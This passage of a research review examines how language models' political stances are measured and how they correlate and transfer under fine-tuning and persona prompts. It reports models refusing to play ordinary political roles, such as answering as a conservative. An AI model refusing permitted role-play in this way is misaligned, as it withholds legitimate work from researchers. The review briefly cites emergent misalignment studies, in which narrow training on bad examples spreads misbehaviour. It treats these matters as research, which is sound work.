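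The survey results for single issues are more mixed. Aldahoul and colleagues put them on a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. About half of the scores were below 0, and only about 3% were above 1. These are some of the results for taxes and immigration, from questions asked in 2024:

| Respondent | Taxes | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.08 | 0.41 |
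| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.45 | −0.44 |
| Phi 3.5 MoE | 1.23 | −0.04 |
| Grok 4 | 0.71 | −0.04 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | −0.76 | 0.80 |

Across the full list of models, those that scored more conservative on taxes did not score more conservative on immigration. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, was to the right of the average strong Republican on taxes and to the left of the average strong Democrat on immigration. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, scored very left-wing on taxes and conservative on immigration.

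This is weak evidence that the two stances are unrelated in language models. Most of the models scored exactly −0.04 on immigration, probably because they gave identical answers to a small number of questions. If so, one different answer could move a model's score by about 0.4. Rapoport's objection applies here, because we can't learn much from a correlation when nearly all the models give the same answers.

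The profiles also depend on the questions. Mistral Large's conservative score on policing (0.84) came from the 2022 questions. With the 2024 questions, it scored −0.28 on a scale that combined policing and gun control. Its immigration score barely changed (−0.46 and −0.44).

Mixed profiles appear in ordinary conversations too. Aldahoul and colleagues took political questions from 883 real ChatGPT conversations and gave them to five other models. Three LLM judges classified the answers as liberal, conservative or neutral. Grok 4.1 Fast had the smallest overall lean, with 20.4% liberal and 13.4% conservative answers, and the highest share of conservative answers. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance, and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems. In the Swedish study of written texts, Grok was also to the right of the other models on some issues. The judges agreed only moderately,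 with an average kappa of 0.38, so small differences between the models may not be real.

### Correlations across models

In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) looked for links between a wider range of topics. They gave ten models a survey on 20 topics, with 12 to 38 questions on each. Fourteen of the topics had two opposing positions, such as support for and opposition to immigration. The researchers averaged each model's answers on each topic, on a scale from −1 to +1, and correlated the averages across the ten models.

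Some of the correlations were expected. Models with stronger support for adoption rights also had stronger support for surrogacy (a correlation of about 0.91), and both topics grouped with women's rights and environmentalism. Socialism and individualism had a strong negative correlation. More surprisingly, support for immigration correlated with secularism and with caution about AI. Kour and colleagues suggest that the models may link attitudes to immigration with attitudes to religion and technological risk, possibly because of biases in their training data.

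Chance could explain some of these results. Fourteen topics make 91 pairs, and with only ten models, chance alone would typically produce four or five correlations stronger than 0.63, positive or negative.

The correlations may also arise because some models generally give stronger answers than others. The models leaned towards immigration, secularism and caution about AI, so the correlations mostly reflect how far they leaned rather than which side they took. A model that answers everything strongly will score high on all three topics, even if the topics are unrelated. GPT-4 Turbo had the most extreme averages on secularism and AI, and a strongly pro-immigration average. But it gave valid answers to only 28% of the secularism questions and 47% of the immigration questions, so its averages on those two topics are based on a minority of the questions.

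Kour and colleagues didn't give their survey to people, so it's also unclear whether only language models show the surprising combination. One of the ten models, Llama 3.3, generated the questions, and no outside experts checked them for balance.

### Knowing which opinions people combine

A language model can predict which opinions people tend to hold together without showing the same combinations in its own answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) tested whether GPT-4o could make such predictions. They first had 376 Americans rate their agreement with 64 statements on a five-point scale. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to agree that more guns are bad for society (correlation 0.58).

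The researchers then gave GPT-4o a person's answer to one statement and had it predict that person's answer to another. They did this for every pair of statements and all five possible answers, which took 20,160 prompts. For each pair, they calculated the correlation between the answers they gave GPT-4o and the answers it predicted.

GPT-4o's correlations matched the human ones well, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two sets. The figure was still 0.72 for pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning, so the match didn't come only from statements that resembled each other. But GPT-4o exaggerated the links. Many of its correlations were close to −1 or 1, while the human ones ranged from −0.65 to 0.76.

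The method probably caused part of the exaggeration. Each correlation is based on five predictions, which contain almost no random variation. If the supplied answer rises from 1 to 5 and GPT-4o predicts 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, the correlation is 0.89, even though three of the five predictions are the same. People who share an opinion on one statement often answer another differently, which lowers the human correlations.

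Predicting an individual's answers is a harder test. When Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o a person's answers to the eight statements closest in meaning to a target statement, it predicted the person's exact answer to the target 45.2% of the time. Chance would give 29.4%, and a statistical model trained on the survey data reached 49.6%. When the eight statements were not similar in meaning to the target, GPT-4o's accuracy fell only to 41.9%. Only 85 of the 376 participants were Republicans, so the results may be less reliable for combinations of opinions common among conservatives.

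GPT-4o has therefore learned much of what Converse called "what goes with what", at least for Americans. We can't infer from this which opinions its own answers will combine. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked it policy questions, its answers were close to those of strong Democrats, or further left, on nearly every issue. The researchers had told the models to pretend to be an American voter, so the answers could partly reflect what the models had learned about voters. But most answers stayed the same when the researchers removed that instruction.

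A developer who has made a model more conservative on taxes could easily mistake its predictions about voters for its own stance. If the developer asks how a voter who opposes higher taxes would feel about immigration, the model may correctly predict a conservative answer, but it might have predicted the same before the change. To find out whether the model's own stance on immigration has moved, the developer has to ask about immigration without describing a voter.

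## What a correlation between two opinions predicts about an intervention

We can use a correlation between two opinions to guess one from the other, but not to predict what will happen if someone changes one of them. Suppose support for smaller government and support for less immigration have a correlation of 0.48 in a group of people or models, and a developer then trains one model to favour smaller government. The model's support for less immigration could rise by more than we would guess from the correlation, by exactly as much, or not at all, depending on why the two opinions were correlated.

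### Three explanations of the same correlation

One explanation is a common ideology, which can't be observed directly but makes a person or a model more or less conservative and so influences both stances. An intervention that changes the ideology moves both stances, while one that affects only the stance on government doesn't change the stance on immigration. Both kinds of intervention may be possible in language models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) identified some neurons (units inside the model) that affect a model's stances on many political topics and others that affect its stance on only one.

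Another explanation is that one opinion directly influences the other. Someone who wants a smaller government might oppose immigration because they expect immigrants to use public services. *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics* treats a person's belief system as a network of attitudes and identities that affect each other. If the stance on government influences the stance on immigration, changing the first will change the second. Changing the stance on immigration won't affect the stance on government unless the influence also runs the other way.

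The two stances could also be linked because many authors who argue for smaller government also argue for less immigration, and a model may learn from their texts that the same kind of person argues for both. New training examples that resemble such an author's work may then make the model write like that author about immigration too, while examples that resemble an economics textbook may not. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a similar explanation for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect advice about car maintenance, also behaves badly elsewhere.

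Two opinions may be linked because the same authors tend to hold both. This is easy to confuse with a common ideology, but it predicts different side effects. A change in ideology should move each political stance according to how strongly it depends on ideology. A model that imitates particular authors may also pick up their tone, their tastes, and opinions that do not fit on a left-right scale, so the style of the training examples should matter as well as their politics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, the same economic arguments had less effect on other topics when the researchers rewrote them in a chatbot's conversational tone.

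### A worked example

The usual statistical model of a common ideology treats each stance as a multiple of one hidden factor, plus a part that has nothing to do with that factor:

A = 0.8 × I + e₁

B = 0.6 × I + e₂

I is ideology, A is support for smaller government, and B is support for less immigration. Each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and higher values are more conservative. The multipliers 0.8 and 0.6, which are invented for this example, are the *loadings* of the two stances on ideology. Since the stances have only ideology in common, their correlation is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

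If an intervention raises ideology by one unit, A rises by 0.8 and B by 0.6. If it raises only e₁, by 0.8, A still rises by 0.8 but B doesn't change. A regression of B on A, which fits the best straight line for predicting B from A, has a slope of 0.48. It predicts that B will rise by 0.48 × 0.8 ≈ 0.38 in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

| What happens | Shift in A | Shift in B | Regression's prediction for B |
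|---|---|---|---|
| Ideology rises by 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| Only A rises, and the link is a common ideology | 0.8 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Only A rises, and A directly influences B | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The regression correctly describes differences between people. Someone who scores 0.8 above average on A is, on average, 0.64 above average in ideology, because part of their score comes from e₁. Multiplying 0.64 by 0.6 gives the regression's prediction of 0.38. But an intervention can change ideology and e₁ in different proportions from those found in differences between people.

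VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) turn this into a test in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*. If an intervention affects the stances only through the common factor, then dividing each stance's shift by its loading must give the same number, as 0.8/0.8 and 0.6/0.6 do. If A moves and B doesn't, the intervention can't be acting only through the common factor, however well the model fits the correlations. They applied the test to answers from a life satisfaction questionnaire and data on later deaths, and found strong evidence against a single underlying "life satisfaction" that explains the link between them.

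One correlation isn't enough to work out the loadings, since 0.48 could be 0.8 × 0.6 or 0.96 × 0.5. With a third stance, we can calculate them. If a stance on policing correlates at 0.40 with A and 0.30 with B, the square of A's loading is 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8.

### What happened when researchers changed people's opinions

Coppock and Green (2022) point out in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* that if an intervention moves only the opinion it targets, it can't have worked through a belief system that connects that opinion to the other. If both opinions move, the connection still may not be the reason, because the intervention may have affected each opinion separately. For example, a developer's training examples on taxes that mention illegal workers could change the model's stance on immigration even if its stances on the two topics were completely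 independent.

Coppock and Green had 7,706 Americans in three samples read one of four libertarian newspaper articles or no article. The articles were about railway funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street. Everyone then answered questions on all four subjects. The articles moved opinions on their own subjects by 0.22 to 0.42 standard deviations on average, depending on the sample. The average effect on the other subjects was between −0.02 and 0.01. It was close to zero even in the elite sample of congressional staff, journalists and other professionals.

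Coppock and Green suggest that criticism from other people for being inconsistent could lead these professionals to hold matching opinions, even if changing one opinion doesn't affect the others. In a small additional experiment, Coppock and Green pointed out a contradiction to people who wanted a smaller government but more spending on education. These people then favoured less spending in other areas than similar people who hadn't been told about the contradiction. Preference training could have a similar effect on a language model.

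Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, found more transfer. In two experiments with about 3,000 Americans each, they changed attitudes to terrorism, crime or banking. Other attitudes changed too, and usually changed more if they were closer to the target in a network that the researchers had estimated beforehand. But close links don't always produce transfer. In another of Coppock and Green's experiments, a mention of employers' religious convictions made people more willing to let employers refuse to hire gay people, but no more willing to excuse officials from issuing marriage licences to same-sex couples. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* describes an experiment with 2,414 people in which facts about inequality or social mobility changed beliefs on that subject only, even when the text pointed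 out that the two might be connected. (The estimates for the groups that saw this hint were imprecise.)

Most of this evidence suggests that changing a person's opinion on one issue has only a weak effect on their opinions on related issues. But it is a poor guide to language models, because reading one article is a mild intervention, while fine-tuning changes parameters that a model may use for many topics.

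A low correlation doesn't rule out transfer either. Coppock and Green imagine a group in which two attitudes are almost unrelated, and an intervention that raises both by the same amount for everyone. The attitudes move together, but their correlation stays as low as before.

### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio expresses how far a change has spread:

transfer ratio = shift in the untargeted stance / shift in the targeted stance

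In the worked example, the ratio is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 when ideology changes, 0.48 when A directly influences B, and 0 when only A changes. Unlike a correlation, the ratio depends on which stance is the target. If a developer changed ideology in order to change the stance on immigration, the ratio would be 0.8/0.6 = 1.33. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) uses a similar ratio for emergent misalignment, dividing bad behaviour in untrained areas by bad behaviour in the trained area.

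The ratio becomes unstable when the targeted stance has barely moved. Suppose the stance on immigration shifts by 0.04, with a margin of error of ±0.10. If the targeted stance moved by 0.8, the ratio is 0.05 and could plausibly lie between −0.08 and 0.18. If the targeted stance moved by only 0.1, the ratio is 0.4 and could lie between −0.6 and 1.4, even without counting the uncertainty in the targeted shift.

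Coppock and Green's results show the same problem. In the sample with the largest targeted shift, 0.42 standard deviations, the ratio was 0.8% (95% confidence interval −8.1% to 8.7%). Among the political professionals, whose targeted opinions moved by 0.22 standard deviations, it was 6.4% (−25.7% to 26.2%). Because the same people supplied both shifts, Coppock and Green calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling their respondents and recomputing the ratio. Anyone who reports a transfer ratio should also report the two shifts and an interval, and shouldn't calculate a ratio if the targeted shift could be zero.

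### Noise and the ends of the scale

As Converse's critics pointed out, noisy answers weaken a correlation. By their formula, if the measure of A has a reliability of 0.7 and the measure of B a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation of 0.48 becomes:

0.48 × √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.28

Random noise weakens a correlation but doesn't shrink an average shift, because errors in opposite directions cancel out over many answers. If ideology rises by one unit, B still rises by 0.6 on the original scale. A developer who relied on the observed correlation of 0.28 would expect far too little transfer.

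Noise can still distort the ratio if the researcher divides each shift by the standard deviation of the observed scores, as many studies do. Noise inflates the standard deviation of the noisier measure more, so that measure's shift shrinks more. With these reliabilities, A's shift falls from 0.8 to 0.67 and B's from 0.6 to 0.42, which lowers the ratio from 0.75 to 0.63.

More questions help. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) gives a formula that calculates a questionnaire's reliability from its loadings:

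reliability = (sum of the loadings)² / [(sum of the loadings)² + sum of the unexplained variances]

Suppose each immigration question has a loading of 0.6 on the overall stance on immigration, leaving an unexplained variance of 0.64. One question then has a reliability of 0.36, while ten questions together have a reliability of 36/(36 + 6.4) = 0.85.

Asking more questions won't help detect a shift if the model's answers are already near the end of the scale. A model that scores −0.95 on immigration, where −1 is the most liberal score, can become more liberal by only 0.05. Training it to give more liberal answers about taxes would appear to have almost no effect on its immigration score, even if the two stances were closely linked.

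In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models read long political texts and then choose between opposing positions on 51 issues. GPT-5 initially chose the conservative position 21.6% of the time. Conservative texts moved it 7.2 points right, while progressive texts moved it only 1.4 points left. Geng and colleagues think this kind of difference arises because the models start out progressive and have more room to move right. Grok 4, which started at 41.3%, moved 2.2 points right after reading conservative texts and 15.2 points left after reading progressive ones.

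Answer probabilities can show changes that don't appear in the chosen answers. A model that gives the liberal answer a probability of 99% before training and 95% afterwards will nearly always choose that answer in both cases. In log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), that fall is as large as one from 50% to 16%. Log-odds are a debatable choice of scale, since most users would never notice the change from 99% to 95%.

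### Correlations across people, models and personas

Researchers calculate correlations across people, across models, and across the personas that one model plays. Rapoport's objection applies to all three, since none shows how two stances are linked inside a single person or model. Grossmann, in *How we connect our political beliefs*, summarises research by Mark Brandt, who found that beliefs which go together in society needn't be connected the same way in one person's mind. *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs* estimates one network for a whole group, because its methods couldn't estimate one for each individual.

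A correlation across models mostly reflects differences in how developers built them. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found one dominant dimension of variation across 50 models that answered 45 questionnaires. Changing one model's answers on a single topic doesn't necessarily move the model along that dimension, for the same reason that raising only e₁ doesn't change ideology.

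Some studies combine several kinds of variation. The factor analysis in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) treats each run of each model as an observation, so 25 models with 15 runs each become 375 observations. The correlations then reflect both lasting differences between models and chance differences between runs. Having only 25 models still limits how confident we can be in any finding about how models differ.

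Personas create a different problem because their answers partly reflect what the model has learned about people. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the average correlation between answers to different questions had a median of 0.36 when text-generating models simulated the respondents, compared with 0.25 among the 100 people they simulated. These correlations also differ between models. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), five models simulated answers to the same questionnaire about learning. Gemini and Mistral produced clear clusters of related questions, while Claude's pattern was much less structured. A developer can't use the correlations among one model's simulated voters to predict how another model will respond to training, and shouldn't assume that they predict how the same model will respond.

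### What a fair test needs

A fair test of transfer needs a non-political control, because neutral fine-tuning also shifted political scores in tests by Kamal and colleagues. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to name favourite teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. Instead, the two changed in similar ways, with no consistent lean. Both often rated their support for the immigration enforcement agency ICE at 0 out of 9, compared with 5 for the original model, and both became more favourable to gun rights. Someone who had trained only the coastal copy could easily have concluded, wrongly, from its lower support for ICE that it had moved to the left in general. Terry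 suggests that the copies may just have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent.

The test should include non-political questions as well as non-political training. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, answers to questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious barely moved after training on slanted economics, which makes a general side effect of training less likely. Balanced political text is not a good substitute for non-political training. In the same paper, models trained on balanced economics answers moved to the right, which isn't surprising because a balanced answer lies to the right of a model that leans left.

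Training in both directions also helps to separate transfer from side effects. Suppose right-wing training on taxes moves the stance on immigration 0.30 to the right, and left-wing training on the same questions moves it 0.10 to the right. Half the difference between the two shifts, (0.30 − 0.10)/2 = 0.10, depends on the direction of the training. The average of the two shifts, 0.20, happens either way. (This assumes that the model has room to move in both directions.)

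The developer also needs several training runs, since asking one trained model 500 questions still tests only one run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports single runs for most of its settings but repeats one setting five times with different samples of the training documents. The researchers concluded that a single run was a reasonable guide in that kind of setting, though the repeats didn't cover other models or other sources of randomness. The result can also depend on the starting model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), researchers took copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each one on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer. A developer who repeats the tax training five times on one model learns how reliable the result is for that model, but not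 whether it holds for the next version.

Finally, the developer should write down a prediction before training starts. With dozens of political topics to choose from, the developer could easily find one that moved and explain it afterwards. Terry had registered the questions in advance, so it was clear that the prediction had failed.

Two methods can help predict how fine-tuning will shift a model's opinions. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* recommends putting a few of the training examples in the original model's prompt. This usually shows the direction of the later shift, but fine-tuning can also change opinions on topics that the prompt doesn't affect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) instead compares the original model's activations for each test question with its average activations for the training examples. In all twelve settings, the further a question's activations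 were from that average, the less the training affected the answer. The developer can also use this distance to check whether the stance on immigration moved only because the immigration questions resembled the tax examples.

The test also has to be precise enough to distinguish the predictions. In the worked example, a shift of 0.8 in the stance on government should come with a shift in the stance on immigration of 0.6 if the training changes ideology, 0.38 if one stance influences the other, and 0 if the training changes only its target. A margin of error of ±0.1 is small enough to tell these apart, but with a margin of ±0.3, a result of 0.4 would fit both 0.38 and 0.6.

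## Asking a model to play a political role

A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a conservative voter. It is the weakest way to change a model's political answers, because it leaves the model's parameters alone and has no effect once someone deletes it. It also costs almost nothing to try. To test for transfer, a researcher names an ideology or a single stance in the prompt and then asks about issues that the prompt didn't mention. (In the tests of sycophancy, by contrast, the identity in the prompt was the user's.)

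Suppose a model is told to answer as someone who wants lower taxes, and its answers on immigration also become conservative. The two opinions may be linked inside the model, or the model may just be imitating a familiar type of American who holds both views.

### Combinations that are rare among people

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) were the first to test directly whether models can play people whose opinions don't match their group. Each persona combined a group, such as liberals, conservatives or women, with one of 60 stances from Pew surveys. They call a combination incongruous if belonging to the group makes people less likely to hold the stance. Examples are a conservative who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants and a liberal whose priority is border security. Such people aren't unusual, since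 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

Seven models were asked to write statements that a given persona would agree with but other people wouldn't. GPT-4 then decided which of two opposing stances each statement was more likely to support, and its decisions mostly matched those of human readers. A model's steerability is the share of its statements that support the stance in the prompt.

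On political topics, average steerability was 92.5% for common combinations and 75.9% for rare ones. The gap was smaller for race (7.9 points) and gender (4.7 points). The paper's main result, 9.7%, is the average of the three gaps. When models were given a political stance but no group, steerability was 91.6%. Adding a matching group label therefore raised it by only about 1 point, while adding a mismatched one lowered it by about 16.

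This is a strong effect, because the prompt stated the stance outright and the models didn't have to infer it. Liu and colleagues suspect that models overgeneralise from the group. Most conservatives oppose a path to citizenship, so the word "conservative" makes a model more likely to argue against one even when the prompt asks it to argue in favour.

Preference training made the models better at playing roles in general, but it didn't remove the gap:

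| Model | Training after pretraining | Common political combinations | Rare political combinations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B | Examples only | 90.0% | 63.8% | 26.2 |
| Tulu 2 7B | Examples and preferences | 93.5% | 69.5% | 24.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Examples and preferences | 93.4% | 78.7% | 14.7 |
| Tulu 2 70B | Examples only | 86.3% | 75.6% | 10.7 |
| Tulu 2 70B | Examples and preferences | 90.6% | 81.5% | 9.1 |
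| Llama 2 Chat 70B | Examples and preferences | 94.1% | 78.5% | 15.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Examples and preferences | 100.0% | 83.5% | 16.5 |

The Tulu and Llama Chat models share a base model, but their developers used different data and different preference training methods, so the differences between them may not come from the method alone.

The gains from preference training were also uneven, with the Llama Chat models improving most on stances typical of liberals and of women. When the persona had no group label, 92.2% of their statements supported a path to citizenship when asked to, but only 79.8% supported stricter enforcement when asked to. For the Tulu models without preference training, the figures were 82.0% and 84.0%. The size of the gap between the two stances is uncertain because GPT-4 agreed with human readers less about the citizenship statements than about the enforcement ones,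 partly because some statements supported citizenship with strict conditions.

The models that followed roles best also varied least in how they portrayed them. GPT-3.5 was the most steerable, and its statements for any one persona were far more alike than those of the other models. A model can therefore play a conservative very reliably by repeating one narrow version of conservative views.

### Newer models

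Later studies don't repeat this comparison exactly. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) had three small models predict the survey answers of people with given backstories. They report that models fall back on generic answers when someone's opinions are unusual. But their main accuracy figures pool common and rare combinations, so they can't show whether the 2024 gap persists. Some models refuse roles they treat as contradictory, even when such people exist. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) gives the example of a neurotic, disagreeable accountant.

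The best evidence on current models comes from Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They took real respondents from three American surveys and gave each model the respondents' age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The model then answered the survey as each person, which let the researchers compare the simulated public with the real one. In the table, 1 means that the two are the same:

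| Model | Correlation between unrelated issues | Variation in answers explained by party | Spread of opinion within a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 1.6–2.4 | 2.5–3.2 | 0.83–0.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.0–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 0.56–0.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.7 | 7.6 | 0.41 |

In all three models, simulated voters' opinions were far more closely linked than real people's are. A simulated voter's party predicted most of their other opinions much better than a real voter's party does. The effect was strongest in GPT-6.1 Sol, but that model took only one of the surveys and answered all of a simulated voter's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent. The surveys covered issues such as taxes, climate and guns, but immigration wasn't a main topic.

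Telling the personas that real people hold mixed views lowered the correlations, but mostly by making the answers erratic. Real respondents who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, switched sides 8.1% of the time. Qwen's personas switched 15% to 18% of the time after this and similar remedies.

Giving each persona fixed exceptions worked better, for example that its views on taxes are somewhat more liberal than those of most people who share its politics. With these exceptions and some statistical adjustment, Qwen's correlations between unrelated issues came to within about 10% of the human level. The exceptions didn't carry over to issues that the prompt hadn't named, so a conservative persona given liberal views on taxes in this way will probably stay conservative on immigration.

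*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) gave base models very long life stories for their personas. This brought the models' answers closer to those of real partisans, but the Republican personas still tended to match real Republicans less well than the Democratic personas matched real Democrats.

### The authoritarian-left persona

Party labels combine economic and social opinions. The Political Compass separates them, so Debevc and colleagues could ask for combinations that the American parties don't offer. They gave their eight models five roles, one for each corner of the compass and one for the centre. They measured the share of a model's most likely answers that fell on the requested side of each axis, where guessing gives 50%.

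When playing the authoritarian-left persona, the models gave left-wing answers on economic questions 74% of the time, but authoritarian answers on social questions only 48% of the time. These averages leave out the smallest Gemma model, which scored about 50% in every role. Of the other seven models, only the largest Gemma model gave authoritarian answers more than half the time, at 53%.

Averaging the published results for the same seven models in every role puts the 48% in context:

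| Role | Left-wing economic answers | Authoritarian social answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 37% |
| Libertarian left | 70% | 21% |
| Libertarian right | 32% | 37% |
| Authoritarian left | 74% | 48% |
| Authoritarian right | 38% | 67% |

The authoritarian-left persona raised the authoritarian share of social answers by 11 points compared with no role, from a low starting level. It raised the left-wing share of economic answers by about as much. But the authoritarian-right persona raised the authoritarian share of social answers by 30 points.

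The economic half of a role therefore seems to influence the social answers. Changing "left" to "right" raised the authoritarian share by 16 points in the libertarian roles and by 19 in the authoritarian ones. There was little influence in the other direction, since changing "libertarian" to "authoritarian" moved the economic answers only about 5 points, and to the left. (Each role had its own set of wordings, so these differences may not come from the economic half alone.)

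Debevc and colleagues don't settle why the authoritarian-left role is so hard to elicit. Authoritarian socialists may be rare in the training text, or later training may have made authoritarian answers less likely. Refusals don't explain it, since a search for refusal phrases found them in only 0.04% of the explanations the models wrote in this role for their answers to social statements.

The questionnaire may be partly responsible. In this role, the largest Gemma model rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to class solidarity, and rejected "an eye for an eye" because it preferred rehabilitation. The Compass scores both answers as libertarian, but a real authoritarian socialist might well give them. A fairer test would use statements about issues on which such people take the authoritarian side, such as press censorship.

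Role descriptions several sentences long moved the larger models further along the economic axis than short labels did, but the extra length made no difference for models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. The centrist role mostly made answers milder. The largest Gemma model chose a "strongly" option on 61% of economic statements without a role and on 21% as a centrist, while the left-leaning share of its economic answers fell only from 71% to 64%.

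### Giving sample stances instead of a label

A label such as "left" leaves the model to decide what the left believes. Researchers can instead state opinions on some issues and see whether the model extends the pattern to others. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, compared the two approaches on 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. They tried three kinds of prompt:

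- an instruction to take a left or right position
- the same instruction with a list of positions on nine topics, including immigration
- four sample questions with left-wing or right-wing answers, drawn at random from the nine topics

One sample question asked whether stricter border security should come before any path to citizenship. The researchers measured how much a model's answers differed between the left-wing and right-wing versions of each prompt.

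The instruction had little effect on most models, including GPT-4.1, and adding the list of positions hardly helped. This is surprising, since Debevc and colleagues moved one Gemma model across most of the economic axis by giving it a role. Bianchi and colleagues mostly tested small, older models, and they put four non-political sample questions between the instruction and the real question, which may have weakened the instruction's effect. The political sample answers worked much better. They shifted most models' answers, mainly on economic questions, and the shift grew as the number of samples rose from one to nine.

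Most of this apparent success disappeared when the researchers reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the answer against freedom. A model that had learned an ideology from the samples should have switched from "yes" to "no", but most of the models shifted in the wrong direction. The samples may only have changed how often the models answered "yes", whatever the question meant. Bianchi and colleagues suspect the models' training data included similar questionnaires.

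In the final experiment, which mixed original and reversed questions in six languages, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shifted as expected on both kinds of freedom. Most of the other models shifted little, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly shifted at all in English. So at least two models could extend a set of sample opinions to new questions. But the samples covered several topics, so the experiment doesn't show how a single opinion on taxes would affect answers on immigration.

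*Beyond Demographics* (2024) used surveys of people to map how opinions on 18 topics are related, then gave a model one real person's opinion on one topic. The model's opinions on nearby topics became more like that person's, but its opinions on distant topics didn't. Giving the model only the person's demographic details had no significant effect. So a single opinion in a prompt can shift a model's related opinions, even if the prompt names no party.

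### Refusing the role

When given a political role, some models refuse to answer instead of changing their answers. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, gave 126 political questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They asked each model to answer as itself, as a liberal and as a conservative, and tested each role with no argument, a liberal argument and a conservative argument. The role influenced the responses more than the argument did. When asked to answer as a conservative, Gemma mostly shifted its answers, while Llama often refused, especially on socially disputed topics.

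Even when Llama did answer as a conservative, it gave mostly liberal answers on abortion and climate. Its most conservative answers were on gun control and social welfare. When the researchers added arguments, both models were less consistent as conservatives than as liberals.

Refusals can make a shift look larger than it is. Suppose a model gives 20 conservative and 80 liberal answers to 100 questions about immigration. When asked to play a conservative, it gives 20 conservative answers, 30 liberal ones and 50 refusals. If the researcher leaves out the refusals, the conservative share rises from 20% to 40%, although the number of conservative answers hasn't changed.

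Kabir and colleagues think Llama refuses because it has too few political concepts to argue the conservative side, rather than on principle. They used a tool that breaks a model's activations into separate features, and found that a political statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. They may be right, but a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish it. Llama's developer may have trained it to be more cautious about disputed topics, and the tool for Llama had been built for the base model instead of the chat version.

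### Linked opinions or a stereotype

Most of this evidence suggests that a model given a political label imitates a stereotype. The label can override a stance stated outright in the prompt, and simulated voters' opinions are more ideologically consistent than real voters' opinions. The model's own opinions also seem to matter little. Liu and colleagues compared the side each model chose in a multiple-choice survey with the side it was better at arguing as a persona, and the two matched only 51.5% of the time. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models answering as an American voter of no particular party can combine very conservative positions on taxes with very liberal ones on immigration. The simulated voters' consistency therefore seems to come largely from the label.

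Results are harder to interpret when the prompt doesn't include a political label. In *Beyond Demographics*, giving the model one opinion shifted its related opinions. Links between opinions inside the model would produce this shift, but the model may also have inferred what kind of person holds that opinion and imitated them. Both explanations can be true, since a model can imitate a conservative only if it has learned which opinions conservatives combine.

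The developer could separate the effect of the label from that of the stance by combining every label with every stance on taxes. Here are invented scores for the resulting answers on immigration, from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative):

| Role | Wants higher taxes | Wants lower taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Conservative | +0.4 | +0.5 |

The label moves the immigration score by 1.0 and the stance on taxes moves it by only 0.1, so the model is mostly responding to the label. If the stance had moved the score by 0.5 within each role, a general stereotype of liberals or conservatives couldn't explain that change, though a more specific stereotype, such as one of tax-cutting liberals, still could.

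Using personas from different countries would help rule that out. Ibrahim and colleagues found that economic and social conservatism go together in the United States but not in Hungary. If a preference for lower taxes makes an American persona more hostile to immigration but has no such effect on a Hungarian one, the model is probably imitating what it has learned about each country's voters. If both personas shift equally, the result is ambiguous, because the model might be applying an American stereotype to Hungarians.

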